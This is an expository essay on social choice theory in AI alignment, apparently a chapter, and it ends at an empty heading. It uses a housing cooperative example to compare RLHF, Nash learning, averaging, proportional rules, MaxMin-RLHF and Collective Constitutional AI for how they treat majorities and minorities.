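Suppose handrails have a utility of 1 for each of the cooperative's 40 older residents and 0 for the other 60 members, while the playground has a utility of 0.4 for each of the 60 and 0 for the 40. The average utility is 0.40 for the handrails and 0.24 for the playground. Members answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by $\beta$, which sets how consistently they choose what they prefer. At $\beta = 5$, the older residents pick the handrails 99% of the time and the others pick the playground 88%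 of the time. Only 47% of all answers favour the handrails, so the playground gets the higher score. The distortion is 0.40/0.24, or about 1.7.

If the playground were worth only 0.3 to the 60, they would pick it less consistently, and 51% of answers would favour the handrails. Inconsistent answers are therefore some evidence of how much people care, if the inconsistency comes from weak preferences and not from inattention. Rankings alone do not provide this evidence. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without assumptions about utilities, no deterministic voting rule has an upper limit on its distortion.

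Gölz and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable even with this clue. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$ for some population. At $\beta = 5$ the bound is 2.5, so people may get only 40% of the possible benefit. Losses come close to this level when a small minority cares a lot and almost everyone else barely cares.

RLHF does worse in the worst case. If trainers can change the language model freely, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ for some population. If trainers limit how far the model can move from its original behaviour, Gölz and colleagues found cases where distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, distortion can have no upper limit.

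In 2026 Haghtalab, one of the three, published a more favourable analysis with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model produced before RLHF. If the two match, and the trainers cap the reward scores, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. With a mismatch, distortion also grows with the logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's probabilities in the two sources. That logarithm is 2.3 for a tenfold difference and 6.9 for a thousandfold difference, so the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

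The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. The favourable result applies best when a laboratory collects comparisons of outputs from the model it is about to train. Reusing old comparisons of another model's outputs is riskier. The later paper's subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", but in bad cases people can still get well under half of the possible benefit.

### Training against an opponent

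The main alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, replaces scores with a model that estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. This model can represent preferences that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The trainers then have a language model compete against an opponent, often a version of itself, to produce the response that people would prefer. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can improve its chances by changing how it responds.

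For a single prompt, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a term from social choice theory for a set of probabilities for the options that no other set would beat on average in head-to-head votes. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so Nash learning picks A in the 51 to 49 example. If majorities form a circle, the lottery divides the probability among several options. For the circle in the Oakland school election, a maximal lottery based on the three margins gives Hutchinson a 62% chance, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%.

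Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning has a distortion of about $\beta/2$, the lowest that any method can guarantee, even when the model must stay close to its original behaviour. That bound applies to the worst case, and the Borda count can do better in particular cases. In the 51 to 49 example, if everyone values a first choice at 2, a second at 1 and a third at 0, the average value is 1.49 for B and 1.02 for A.

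Liu and colleagues see Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it mixes at least three responses when there is no Condorcet winner. But this mixing doesn't protect a minority when there is a Condorcet winner. In the 51 to 49 example, unrestricted Nash learning always produces A, the response the 49 like least, while RLHF with a moderate push would produce their favourite, B, more than half the time. Nash learning also only partly solves the problem of repeated answers, since exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery but near-copies can.

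### Effects on each person

Both methods usually work from anonymous comparisons, which limits what any rule can do. Suppose 100 people each compare two responses once, and the answers split 50–50. The split could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half strongly favour one response and half the other. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart. They add that the time people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

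If designers know how much each person cares, they can calculate how a system affects each of them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure each person's gain or loss compared with a system that chooses between the two options by coin toss. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, so a single list of numbers, which they call the system's impact, determines the effect on every person.

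The cooperative's choice between the playground and the handrails shows what such a calculation can reveal. The playground is worth 0.4 to each of the 60.

| Chance of choosing the playground | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
| 0% | −0.20 | +0.50 | +0.08 |

Always choosing the playground, as most of the answers recommended, is worse on average than tossing a coin, while always choosing the handrails gives the highest average gain. If the designers also require that nobody loses more than 0.10, the best system chooses the playground a quarter of the time, which halves the average gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to find the best system under such limits, including a rule that protects whoever is worst off.

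Members could exaggerate how much they care to shift these figures. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following one randomly chosen person's preferences removes this incentive, and so does voting separately on each decision. Their method also depends on comparing different people's utilities, which Arrow rejected.

### What laboratories do

The evidence on how laboratories combine annotators' answers today is thin and mostly second-hand. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure as fitting a single reward model to pooled judgments, which leads towards the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues report a practice of taking majority votes first, which leads towards the Copeland rule. Their sources include papers from 2020 and 2022, so current systems may not follow this practice. The two procedures can choose different winners from the same answers, and outsiders cannot easily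 tell which rule shaped a particular chatbot.

The majority result can also depend on which annotators' answers count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators don't hold a settled view on the questions they answer. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from two RLHF datasets, the majority's judgment about harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these annotators may leave better evidence of what annotators think, but it also excludes the votes of the people removed.

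The voting rule is easier to identify on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two language models. According to Gölz and colleagues, the leaderboard combines all users' choices with one Bradley–Terry model, which is effectively a Borda count. A language model could therefore rank first even if most users preferred another model's answers.

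## How a majority can dominate through an automated system

Any method of combining preferences leaves some people with a result they didn't want. People who lose sometimes complain of the tyranny of the majority, a phrase that *Alexis de Tocqueville's Perspective from France* traces to John Adams and that Tocqueville made popular. The phrase covers several complaints, some much more serious than others.

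### Madison, Tocqueville and Mill

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution, James Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest goes against other citizens' rights or the community's lasting interests. The other voters can defeat a minority faction at the next vote, but voting doesn't protect them from a majority faction. One of his examples is taxation, where the majority is in effect judging its own case because it saves its own money by overtaxing the smaller group.

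Madison thought that people would always form factions, so he looked for ways to limit the damage. He argued that a large country contains so many interests that a majority is unlikely to share a motive for harming everyone else. Even if it does, its members will struggle to learn how many they are and to act together, especially since people with an unjust purpose hesitate to discuss it with strangers. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), he also considered protecting the minority through an authority independent of the majority, such as a hereditary ruler. He thought this unreliable because the ruler might side with the majority or turn against both the majority and the minority.

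The cooperative's software removes some of these obstacles. Sixty families might never have discovered that they all preferred parking spaces to a working lift, and few would have wanted to say so at a meeting in front of a neighbour with a walking frame. Software that reads surveys and maintenance requests can count their preferences without anyone having to speak up, and it then orders the work. A variety of interests could still protect minorities in a large, mixed population, but it does little to protect them in the cooperative, where the same 60 families agree on nearly everything.

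Alexis de Tocqueville argued in *Democracy in America* (1835) that a wronged person in the United States had no source of help independent of the majority, which formed public opinion, controlled the legislature, appointed the executive and sat on juries. He also distinguished tyranny from arbitrary power, because a majority can oppress people through properly made laws that officials apply consistently. Software that follows the same rule in every case could likewise be tyrannical without being arbitrary.

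John Stuart Mill pointed out in *On Liberty* (1859) that "the people" who exercise power are not always the people subject to it, and that the will of the people in practice means the will of the most numerous or the most active part of them. Software that learns from maintenance requests could easily mistake the most active members for the majority. Mill also feared that people could use public opinion to punish others for how they live, even without a law. He argued that society may use law or public opinion to force people to do something only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good.

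### Four complaints

The mildest complaint about majority rule is that a group can lose a single vote. If the playground beats the handrails by 60 to 40 in March, the 40 are disappointed, but either result would have disappointed someone. Tocqueville thought that American parties accepted the majority's right to decide because each hoped to benefit from it later. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan quote Baharad and Nitzan's distinction between tyranny and "majority decisiveness". Majority decisiveness means only that a majority that agrees gets its way. The winners may be different people each time, and what they want may be just.

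Losing every vote is more serious. A persistent minority is a group that the same majority outvotes repeatedly, like the 40 who lose all ten questions in a year. If 40 members were randomly selected to lose each time, any given member would have about one chance in 10,000 of losing all ten. Tocqueville noticed that some minorities can never win because they would have to give up the thing in dispute. An aristocracy, for example, can't become a majority and keep its privileges. The older residents are in a similar position, since they can't become younger to join the families. They can object to always losing even if each decision is reasonable, so an inspector who checked the software's decisions one at a time would miss the problem.

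People can also lose a vote on something that matters far more to them than to the winners, even if they usually win. Suppose one of the 60 starts using a wheelchair. She still wins the votes on the playground, the laundry room and the parking spaces, but she loses the one on the lift. That vote now matters more to her than all the others together because she can't get out of the building without a lift, and a count of her wins wouldn't show this.

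The last complaint is about losing a basic right. Suppose 95 members want the software to stop one resident from holding prayer meetings in her own flat, although the meetings disturb nobody. A single decision to do so would wrong her. Mill's harm principle rules it out however large the majority is, because she is harming no one. Weighing preferences by their strength would not reliably protect her either, because the combined preferences of 95 people who strongly dislike her religion may outweigh hers.

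*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raises this problem for AI systems that learn from crowdsourced moral judgments, and calls it "the tyranny of the mean". Averaging many guesses about the weight of an ox works well because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. But the average moral judgment often just reflects the majority's view. In some parts of Europe, most people are prejudiced against Roma people, and a model trained on the population's judgments could inherit that prejudice.

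It isn't always clear which complaint applies. The woman in the wheelchair could say that being able to leave home is a right, and her neighbours could reply that it is a strong preference to be weighed against others in the budget. The answer matters to a designer because a system that weighs preferences by strength might help the woman but endanger the resident who holds prayer meetings.

### Counting how much people care

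When a majority vote compares two options, a member who barely cares counts as much as one who cares enormously. The Borda count lets members express a little of how strongly they feel, since placing several options between a favourite and its rival increases the favourite's lead. But it gives every step in a ranking the same weight, however much that step matters to the member.

Nitzan and Nitzan tried to measure what is lost by following majority rule or the Borda count when the two disagree about a pair of options. The loss under majority rule is the Borda lead it ignores, as a share of the higher Borda score. The loss under the Borda count is the majority's lead in votes, as a share of the majority's votes. In the earlier example, 51 of 100 people preferred A to B, but B had the higher Borda score. The loss from choosing A is (149 − 102)/149, or 32%, and the loss from choosing B is (51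 − 49)/51, or 4%.

The Borda count does much better in this example, but when Nitzan and Nitzan compared expected costs over all possible sets of rankings, majority rule did better than the Borda count, and plurality did better than both. Their comparison treats a percentage of Borda points as being as important as the same percentage of votes, and someone who worries mainly about minorities could reasonably weight them differently. The Borda count doesn't help the 40 in a choice between the playground and the handrails, because with two options it always gives the same result as a majority vote.

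Another proposal they mention, Casella's storable votes, does work with two options. Members can save their vote on one question and use it on a later one. If each of the 40 casts two votes on each of five questions during the year and none on the rest, they have 80 votes on each of the five. They win all five if the 60 cast one vote on every question, though the 60 could start saving votes too. Software that only estimates which option each member prefers can't reproduce this, because it doesn't estimate which questions each member would have saved votes for.

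### Averaging two groups

Averaging people's preferences also partly accounts for how much they care, at least if they report their preferences honestly. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines this for the averaging step that Noothigattu and colleagues used in their system for self-driving cars. It assumes a population made up of a majority and a minority, with identical preferences within each group.

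As in that system, a group's preferences are a list of weights on the features of an outcome. This list is a vector, which can be drawn as an arrow. Suppose the cooperative's options differ in only two features, convenience for families and access for older people. A majority that cares only about convenience has the vector (1, 0), and a minority that cares only about access has the vector (0, 1). All the vectors have length 1. The software averages them in proportion to the size of each group. Only the direction of the average matters, because doubling every weight would not change the rankings.

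The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they agree about every pair of options, at 90 degrees they disagree about half of the pairs, and at 180 degrees they disagree about all of them. If the minority makes up 30% of the population and the angle is 90 degrees, the average is

$$0.7 \times (1, 0) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)$$

which is 23.2 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle from the majority's vector to the average, divided by the angle between the groups:

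$$\frac{23.2}{90} \approx 26\%$$

The same calculation gives the minority's share for other angles, and for a minority as large as the cooperative's.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs of options in dispute | Disputes won by a 30% minority | Disputes won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 26% |
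| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority's influence is always smaller than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups disagree more, because vectors that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel each other. When the two groups' vectors are 180 degrees apart, a 30% minority shortens the average from 1 to 0.4 but doesn't change its direction, so the software makes the same decisions it would make without the minority.

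Whether this is unfair depends on the alternative. If each dispute were decided by a separate majority vote, the minority would lose every one, so averaging is an improvement on that. Under averaging, the minority wins its 26% of disputes when the difference between the two options matters more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much to each of its members as to each member of the majority. Averaging therefore responds to complaints like that of the woman in the wheelchair. But as the groups approach complete opposition, both care about each difference by about the same amount, so the minority rarely has 2.3 times as much at stake.

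These numbers show a failure if a group ought to win a share of disputes equal to its share of the population, but they may show averaging working correctly if decisions ought to produce the greatest total benefit. That defence of averaging relies on all the vectors having the same length, which means nobody cares more than anyone else overall. Feffer (2023) explains in a summary of the paper that equal lengths prevent any one person from having undue influence. The original self-driving car system had no such limit, so a minority that answered very consistently could have won more than the table suggests.

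### When the groups misreport

The majority can take back everything it concedes by reporting false preferences, which nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards. Suppose the angle is again 90 degrees and the minority is 30% of the population. The majority reports (0.90, −0.43) instead of its true vector, (1, 0). In other words, it claims to dislike access for older people, when really it doesn't care either way. The average becomes

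$$0.7 \times (0.90, -0.43) + 0.3 \times (0, 1) \approx (0.63, 0)$$

which points in exactly the majority's true direction, so the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the combined vector point in the majority's preferred direction. The majority's vector has a weight of 0.7 and the minority's only 0.3, so the majority can cancel any sideways pull from the minority and still have some weight left for its own direction.

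This determines what happens if both groups report strategically. A pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a pair of fixed reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. If the minority won any disputes, the majority could switch to a report that wins them all, so the majority must win every dispute in any such equilibrium. The minority's best report in an equilibrium is always at a right angle to the majority's true vector, whatever the minority really wants. In the 90-degree example, the minority's true vector is already at that angle, so the minority reports honestly and loses every dispute, and it could not have done better by lying.

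If the majority reports honestly, a minority can sometimes gain by lying too, for example by understating its disagreement. When the two groups' true preference vectors are 150 degrees apart, a 30% minority that tells the truth wins 13% of disputes. If it instead reports a vector 115 degrees from the majority's, less of its vector is cancelled out, and it wins about 17%.

Sometimes no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. For a minority that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, there is one only if the angle between the groups is less than

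$$180^\circ - \sin^{-1}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

which is about 155 degrees for a 30% minority and 138 degrees for a 40% minority. Beyond that limit, the groups are almost directly opposed. When the majority tilts its report to cancel the minority's pull, it becomes easier for the minority to drag the average round from the other side. The majority then tilts the other way, the minority switches sides again, and no pair of reports is stable. The theorem doesn't say who wins the disputes in this situation, so the majority's complete victory isn't guaranteed when the groups disagree most.

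The groups may not need to conspire. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that each member, acting alone in her own interest, would help produce the same result. But she would have to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine website probably knew neither, and one person among 1.3 million has little reason to find out. In a cooperative that published its software's weights, the 60 could probably work out both.

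### How far the model applies

Real groups are less uniform than these two. Feffer and colleagues chose uniform groups to keep the analysis simple, and say that the problems don't disappear when preferences vary within a group. That seems plausible, but their theorems don't cover that case. If the 60 included parents, cyclists and people who work from home, the older residents might find allies on some questions, as Madison hoped minorities would in a large country.

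The model also assumes that differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The cooperative's ten questions don't fit that assumption if each one offers the families something they want in place of something the older residents want just as much. A 40% minority wins a dispute only when its members care more than 1.5 times as much per person as the majority. Here both groups care equally, so averaging gives all ten decisions to the majority even if everyone is honest. Whoever writes the questions can therefore affect the minority's share of decisions as much as the averaging does.

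Feffer and colleagues considered replacing the average with a median. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. No individual can gain by misreporting their weights, but a coordinated group sometimes can. In the two-group model, more than half of the population reports the majority's weights, so the middle value is always the majority's. The minority therefore loses every dispute even when everyone tells the truth, which is worse for it than averaging. A geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's vector, gives the same result here, and in general it doesn't prevent individuals from gaining by misreporting.

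Feffer and colleagues also considered random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences and so removes any reason to lie. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of supplying the dictator, so on average it decides 30% of disputes. Gibbard, who studied such methods, called them unattractive because they leave too much to chance and ignore everyone but the person chosen. They also cited an objection from Conitzer and others, that people may trust a colleague chosen at random but not a stranger.

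How often the software draws a name greatly affects the chance that the 40 win nothing. If it draws a name for each of the cooperative's ten questions, that chance is only 0.6%. If it draws one name for the whole year, the chance is 60%. Either way, they win four questions on average. A manufacturer that picked one person's preferences and installed them in every car would be drawing only once, and the losing group would lose every dispute for as long as the cars were on the road.

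### Compared with elected majorities

Automation could make domination by a majority worse than it is under elections, partly because an automated system can make many more decisions. In the self-driving car system, a single average settles every future case, and Feffer describes the strategic result as tyranny "over all future decisions". The cooperative's members would notice losing ten votes a year, but they might not notice if software also decided several times a day whose radiator to repair first and always sent the plumber to the families. Each delay would be too small to fight over. Mill thought social pressure could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it reached further into the details of life and left fewer ways to escape, and the same could be true of such a system.

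Separate counts also leave no room for bargaining. Suppose 11 of the 60 badly want a secure bicycle store, the other 49 are against it, and the 40 don't mind either way. At a meeting, the 40 could agree to vote for the bicycle store if the 11 voted for the handrails, and both proposals would pass by 51 to 49. Software that takes the questions one by one finds 60 members against the handrails and 49 to 11 against the bicycle store, so it buys neither, even though its record of everyone's opinions is correct. Such a trade isn't always good for the group, since the other 49 have to help pay for two things they didn't want, but it gives a persistent minority a way to win something.

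Losers in an election also know when they will get another chance. To win the next vote on the handrails, the 40 have to persuade 11 neighbours before a known date. If software decides from past data, perhaps nobody knows when it will next update its estimate of members' preferences. This makes Tocqueville's reason for accepting defeat, the hope of winning later, much weaker. Designers could avoid this by announcing update dates and inviting members to correct their estimated preferences, though the system would then look much like a regular vote.

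A system can also pool the preferences of people who would never have voted in the same election. Feffer and colleagues cite a study by Pugnetti and Schläpfer, which found that Swiss residents' preferences about how self-driving cars should behave differed from those in other countries. A view that most Swiss people hold could easily be a small minority view worldwide. Switzerland can pass its own traffic laws, but a car that follows the worldwide average would then go against the Swiss majority on Swiss roads.

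But elected majorities dominate minorities too. Madison and Tocqueville were writing about legislatures. Madison predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its majority factions would oppress people so often that those same factions would soon call for a power independent of the people. In the cooperative, a simple majority vote on each question produces the same ten defeats as the software. Members can make bargains against the 40 as well as with them. The software makes things worse only if the vote it replaces came with real debate, changing alliances or a chance to bargain.

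Bias is also easier to measure in software than in an electorate. An auditor could run the cooperative's software on hundreds of invented questions, count how often the older residents win, and then repeat the test with 50 of them instead of 40, which nobody can do with a real election. But the auditor needs access to the software and has to know who belongs to which group, which is harder when the groups are less obvious than they are in this building. She also has to decide what to measure, since a system that gives the 40 exactly four wins out of ten may give them the four they care about least. Somebody then has to act on the findings. If only a board elected by the 60 can change the software, the 40 may keep losing even after they learn exactly how often they lose.

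## Proportional shares and protected rights

The 40 who always lose, the woman in the wheelchair, and the resident who holds prayer meetings have different complaints against majority rule. Researchers and philosophers have proposed remedies for all three, but a remedy that helps one may do nothing for the others, or even make them worse off.

### A fair share of the decisions

The obvious remedy for a group that always loses is to let it win some of the time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, defined a fair share for $n$ voters who make $T$ decisions, one per round. Each voter approves one or more options in every round, and a group agrees in a round if there is an option that all its members approve. A group with a share $\alpha$ of the voters that agrees in every round should get at least $\alpha T$ of the decisions,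 rounded down. The cooperative's 40 should therefore get at least 0.4 × 10 = 4 of the ten decisions.

A group's members may agree on one option and still differ about others, so it is less obvious what it means for the group to get a decision. Chandak and colleagues use four axioms, two of which come from earlier work by Bulteau and colleagues. PJR stands for proportional justified representation, and EJR for extended justified representation.

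| | The group agrees in all $T$ rounds | The group agrees in only $k$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member approves each of the decisions, but it can be a different member each time | Weak PJR: $\alpha T$ decisions | PJR: $\alpha k$ decisions |
| The same member approves all of them | Weak EJR: $\alpha T$ decisions | EJR: $\alpha k$ decisions |

Suppose all 40 older residents approve a lift repair every time, half of them also approve new lighting, and the other half also approve benches. If the software picks lighting twice, benches twice and the families' choice six times, four of the ten decisions each please at least one older resident, which is enough for Weak PJR. But no individual older resident is pleased more than twice, so Weak EJR fails.

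The guarantee to a single member is stronger than it may sound because the axiom applies to every group that is large enough. If we set aside the member with four wins, the other 39 are still entitled to three, so one of them must have at least three. Repeating this step shows that the 40 members average at least 1.6 wins each. That is well short of four, but AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, notes that some groups' preferences make it impossible to give every member a full share.

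Because the axioms cover any set of voters who happen to agree, the software also doesn't need a list of groups or data on who is old or who has children.

### Three rules that produce fair shares

Sequential Phragmén adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in 1894. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the rule divides among the people who approve the chosen option, giving more to those who have carried less so far. In every round, the rule picks the option that keeps the largest total load on any one person as small as possible. People who have won often already carry a heavy load, which makes it harder for them to win again.

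In the cooperative, each of the 60 takes on 1/60 when the families win, and each of the 40 takes on 1/40 when the older residents win.

| Round | Load per family member if the families win | Load per older resident if they win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.025 | families |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.025 | older residents |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.050 | families |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | tie, say families |
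| 5 | 0.067 | 0.050 | older residents |

After five rounds, everyone has a load of 0.05, and the pattern repeats. After ten rounds, the count is 6 to 4, whereas majority rule would give 10 to 0.

The Method of Equal Shares is a rule from participatory budgeting, adapted to a series of decisions. Every voter starts with 1 unit, each decision costs $n/T$, here 10 units, and the rule picks the option that costs each supporter least. The 60 can buy a decision for 0.17 each, while the 40 older residents would have to pay 0.25 each. The families therefore win the first six rounds, run out of money and lose the last four. The final count is again 6 to 4, but the older residents don't win a decision until the seventh round.

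Proportional Approval Voting considers all the decisions together and selects the set with the highest total score. Each voter adds 1 point for a first win, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. The families' sixth win adds 60 × 1/6 = 10 points, and the older residents' fourth adds 40 × 1/4 = 10. A seventh win for the families would add only about 8.6, so giving them the older residents' fourth win would lower the total.

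| Rule | What it must know in advance | Strongest guarantee | Who wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | nothing | PJR | wins alternate, more or less |
| Method of Equal Shares | the number of rounds | Weak EJR | families first, then older residents |
| Proportional Approval Voting | every voter's approvals in every round | EJR | any order |

Chandak and colleagues cite a proof by Elkind and colleagues that no rule can guarantee EJR without seeing future approvals. The Method of Equal Shares can also leave a group with nothing if its members agree only in the early rounds. Suppose 70 members agree with one another in all ten rounds, while the other 30 agree with one another in the first seven and then each want something different. The 70 buy the first seven decisions. After that nobody can afford anything, and the usual ways of filling the last three rounds give those to the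 70 as well. PJR entitles the 30 to two decisions (0.3 × 7 = 2.1, rounded down), but they get none. Sequential Phragmén would have given them the third and sixth decisions.

The cooperative knows it has ten questions a year, so it could collect everyone's approvals in January and use Proportional Approval Voting. With many voters and questions, finding the best set of decisions can take too long to be practical, but a faster approximate version keeps the same guarantees. No one knows in advance how many accidents a self-driving car will face, so Sequential Phragmén is the only one of the three rules that suits it.

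### Countries as voters

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine answers about self-driving cars. Because each visitor gave so few answers, they trained one preference model per country and treated the 197 models as voters. They ran 100 rounds with 100 options each, and in each round every country approved the option its model ranked highest. For comparison, they trained one model on 100 answers from every country and used it alone to choose the options.

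The combined model picked the same option as a count of approvals in 84% of rounds. Although it was trained on equal numbers of answers from each country, it behaved much like a plurality vote instead of blending their views. Five rules that aim for proportionality, including the three above, spread satisfaction more evenly and left the bottom quarter of countries better off. According to AIhub, the combined model's average satisfaction was only slightly higher.

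The researchers made disagreement likely by drawing the options from the 500 outcomes, out of 240,000, on which the country models differed most. When the options were chosen at random, the countries mostly agreed, so a proportional rule had less to fix. Each country also counted as one voter regardless of population, and its single model did not represent minorities within the country separately. The experiment shows that a proportional rule can protect outvoted countries, but it did not test whether such a rule would protect outvoted people.

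The same researchers also used real ballots, including those from 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 issues and 1,682 voters each. Proportional Approval Voting produced more equal satisfaction than the rule the county used, and average satisfaction was almost as high. If that holds elsewhere, the majority may lose surprisingly little under fair shares. This is plausible where voters fall into many overlapping groups, but in the cooperative the 60 lose every decision that the 40 gain.

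### Where fair shares fall short

Counting wins gives a hallway lamp the same weight as a lift. In the Phragmén example, the 40 win the second question and lose the third. If the second was about the lamp and the third about the lift, they would have done better to approve nothing in round 2. Their load would have stayed at zero, and they would have won the lift with a load of 0.025 against 0.050. But they could have known this only if somebody had told them which question came next. Whoever writes the agenda could also add trivial questions to use up the group's share. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues by importance, but then someone has to set the weights, and members have a reason to exaggerate.

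Members can also gain by hiding what they like. Someone who pretends to dislike a decision that will pass anyway takes on none of its load and has a stronger claim next time. Peters has proved that no proportional rule of this type can remove every incentive to misreport.

For a single irreversible decision ($T = 1$), $\alpha T$ reaches 1 only if a group includes every voter, so the axioms guarantee nothing to any smaller group. If the cooperative votes once on whether to sell the building, the axioms protect the 40 no better than majority rule does.

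A more serious objection is that the axioms apply regardless of what a group wants. A group of ten members is entitled to one decision in ten. If the only thing they ever approve is a ban on the prayer meetings, a proportional rule must adopt the ban once, and a permanent ban only has to pass once. A rule meant to help people who always lose votes can therefore endanger the person with the most to lose, whom a majority vote might have protected by rejecting the ban all ten times.

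Proportional shares also make little sense where there is a correct answer. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that 60% of the people rating a chatbot's answers dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. Combining the ratings separately for each prompt would remove emojis, while a proportional rule would recommend them for about 40% of prompts. That seems fair for emojis, but if 40% of raters wrongly believe that a drug is safe, nobody should want a chatbot to agree with them 40% of the time. Peters acknowledges that ratings mix judgments of quality with matters of taste. To use a proportional rule, trainers would first have to separate the two, and they would need to know who gave each rating.

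### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach seeks a result that every group can accept, without taking turns. One version improves the result for whichever group is worst off. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first measured how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes and varied the groups' relative sizes.

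| Majority to minority | Correct predictions for the majority | Correct predictions for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Guessing would get 50% right, so even at 2:1 the reward model was slightly worse than useless for the minority.

Their remedy starts with several reward models. The software assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts her answers, refits each model to its own annotators and repeats until the groups settle. Training then looks for

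$$\max_{\pi} \min_{u} F_u(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's behaviour and $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward it earns from group $u$. In practice, the software keeps checking which group has the lowest reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original.

In one test, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Ordinary training on the 10:1 data gave win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. On these figures, helping the minority did not lower the majority's win rate. But GPT-4 also judged the answers, and the test used only 50 prompts. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, preferences that a single review can easily satisfy.

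The cooperative's two groups are harder to please together. If the playground is again worth 0.4 to each of the 60 and the handrails 1 to each of the 40, the method would choose the playground 71% of the time, which gives everyone an average of 0.29. The sizes of the groups don't affect this result, so one person who wanted the handrails would have as much influence as 40. That may be right for a woman who can't leave the building, but it is hard to defend for a matter of taste.

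Deciding who is worst off is also technically difficult, because comparisons show only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves its predictions unchanged but makes the group look better off. Trainers therefore have to choose a common zero point, and that choice can determine which group gets help.

### Principles that both sides accept

Majorities and minorities can also look for rules that both accept. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for such rules to use in Constitutional AI, a method that trains a language model to follow a written list of principles. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what the principles should be. The participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements through the website Polis.

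The software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Under group-aware consensus (GAC), a statement that 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one accept scores only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40), even though about 76% of all participants accept it. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so if the two groups agree at the same rate, that rate has to be at least 85%. Even if the whole larger group accepts a statement, the smaller group can keep it out if more than about 28% of its members, or roughly a tenth of all participants, don't agree.

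*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, because the principles of most participants govern everyone. The cut-off is much stricter than a majority, but the objection has some force. A small minority whose members the software splits between the two groups has no veto. Consensus scoring can also stop a majority from imposing principles that others reject, but it can't make the majority give anything up. If the older residents want a rule that favours access and half of the families refuse, the rule fails.

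Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the public's version showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The participants disagreed very little about most statements, so the experiment is a better test of whether public input can work than of how the method handles serious conflict.

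### Statements written for a whole group

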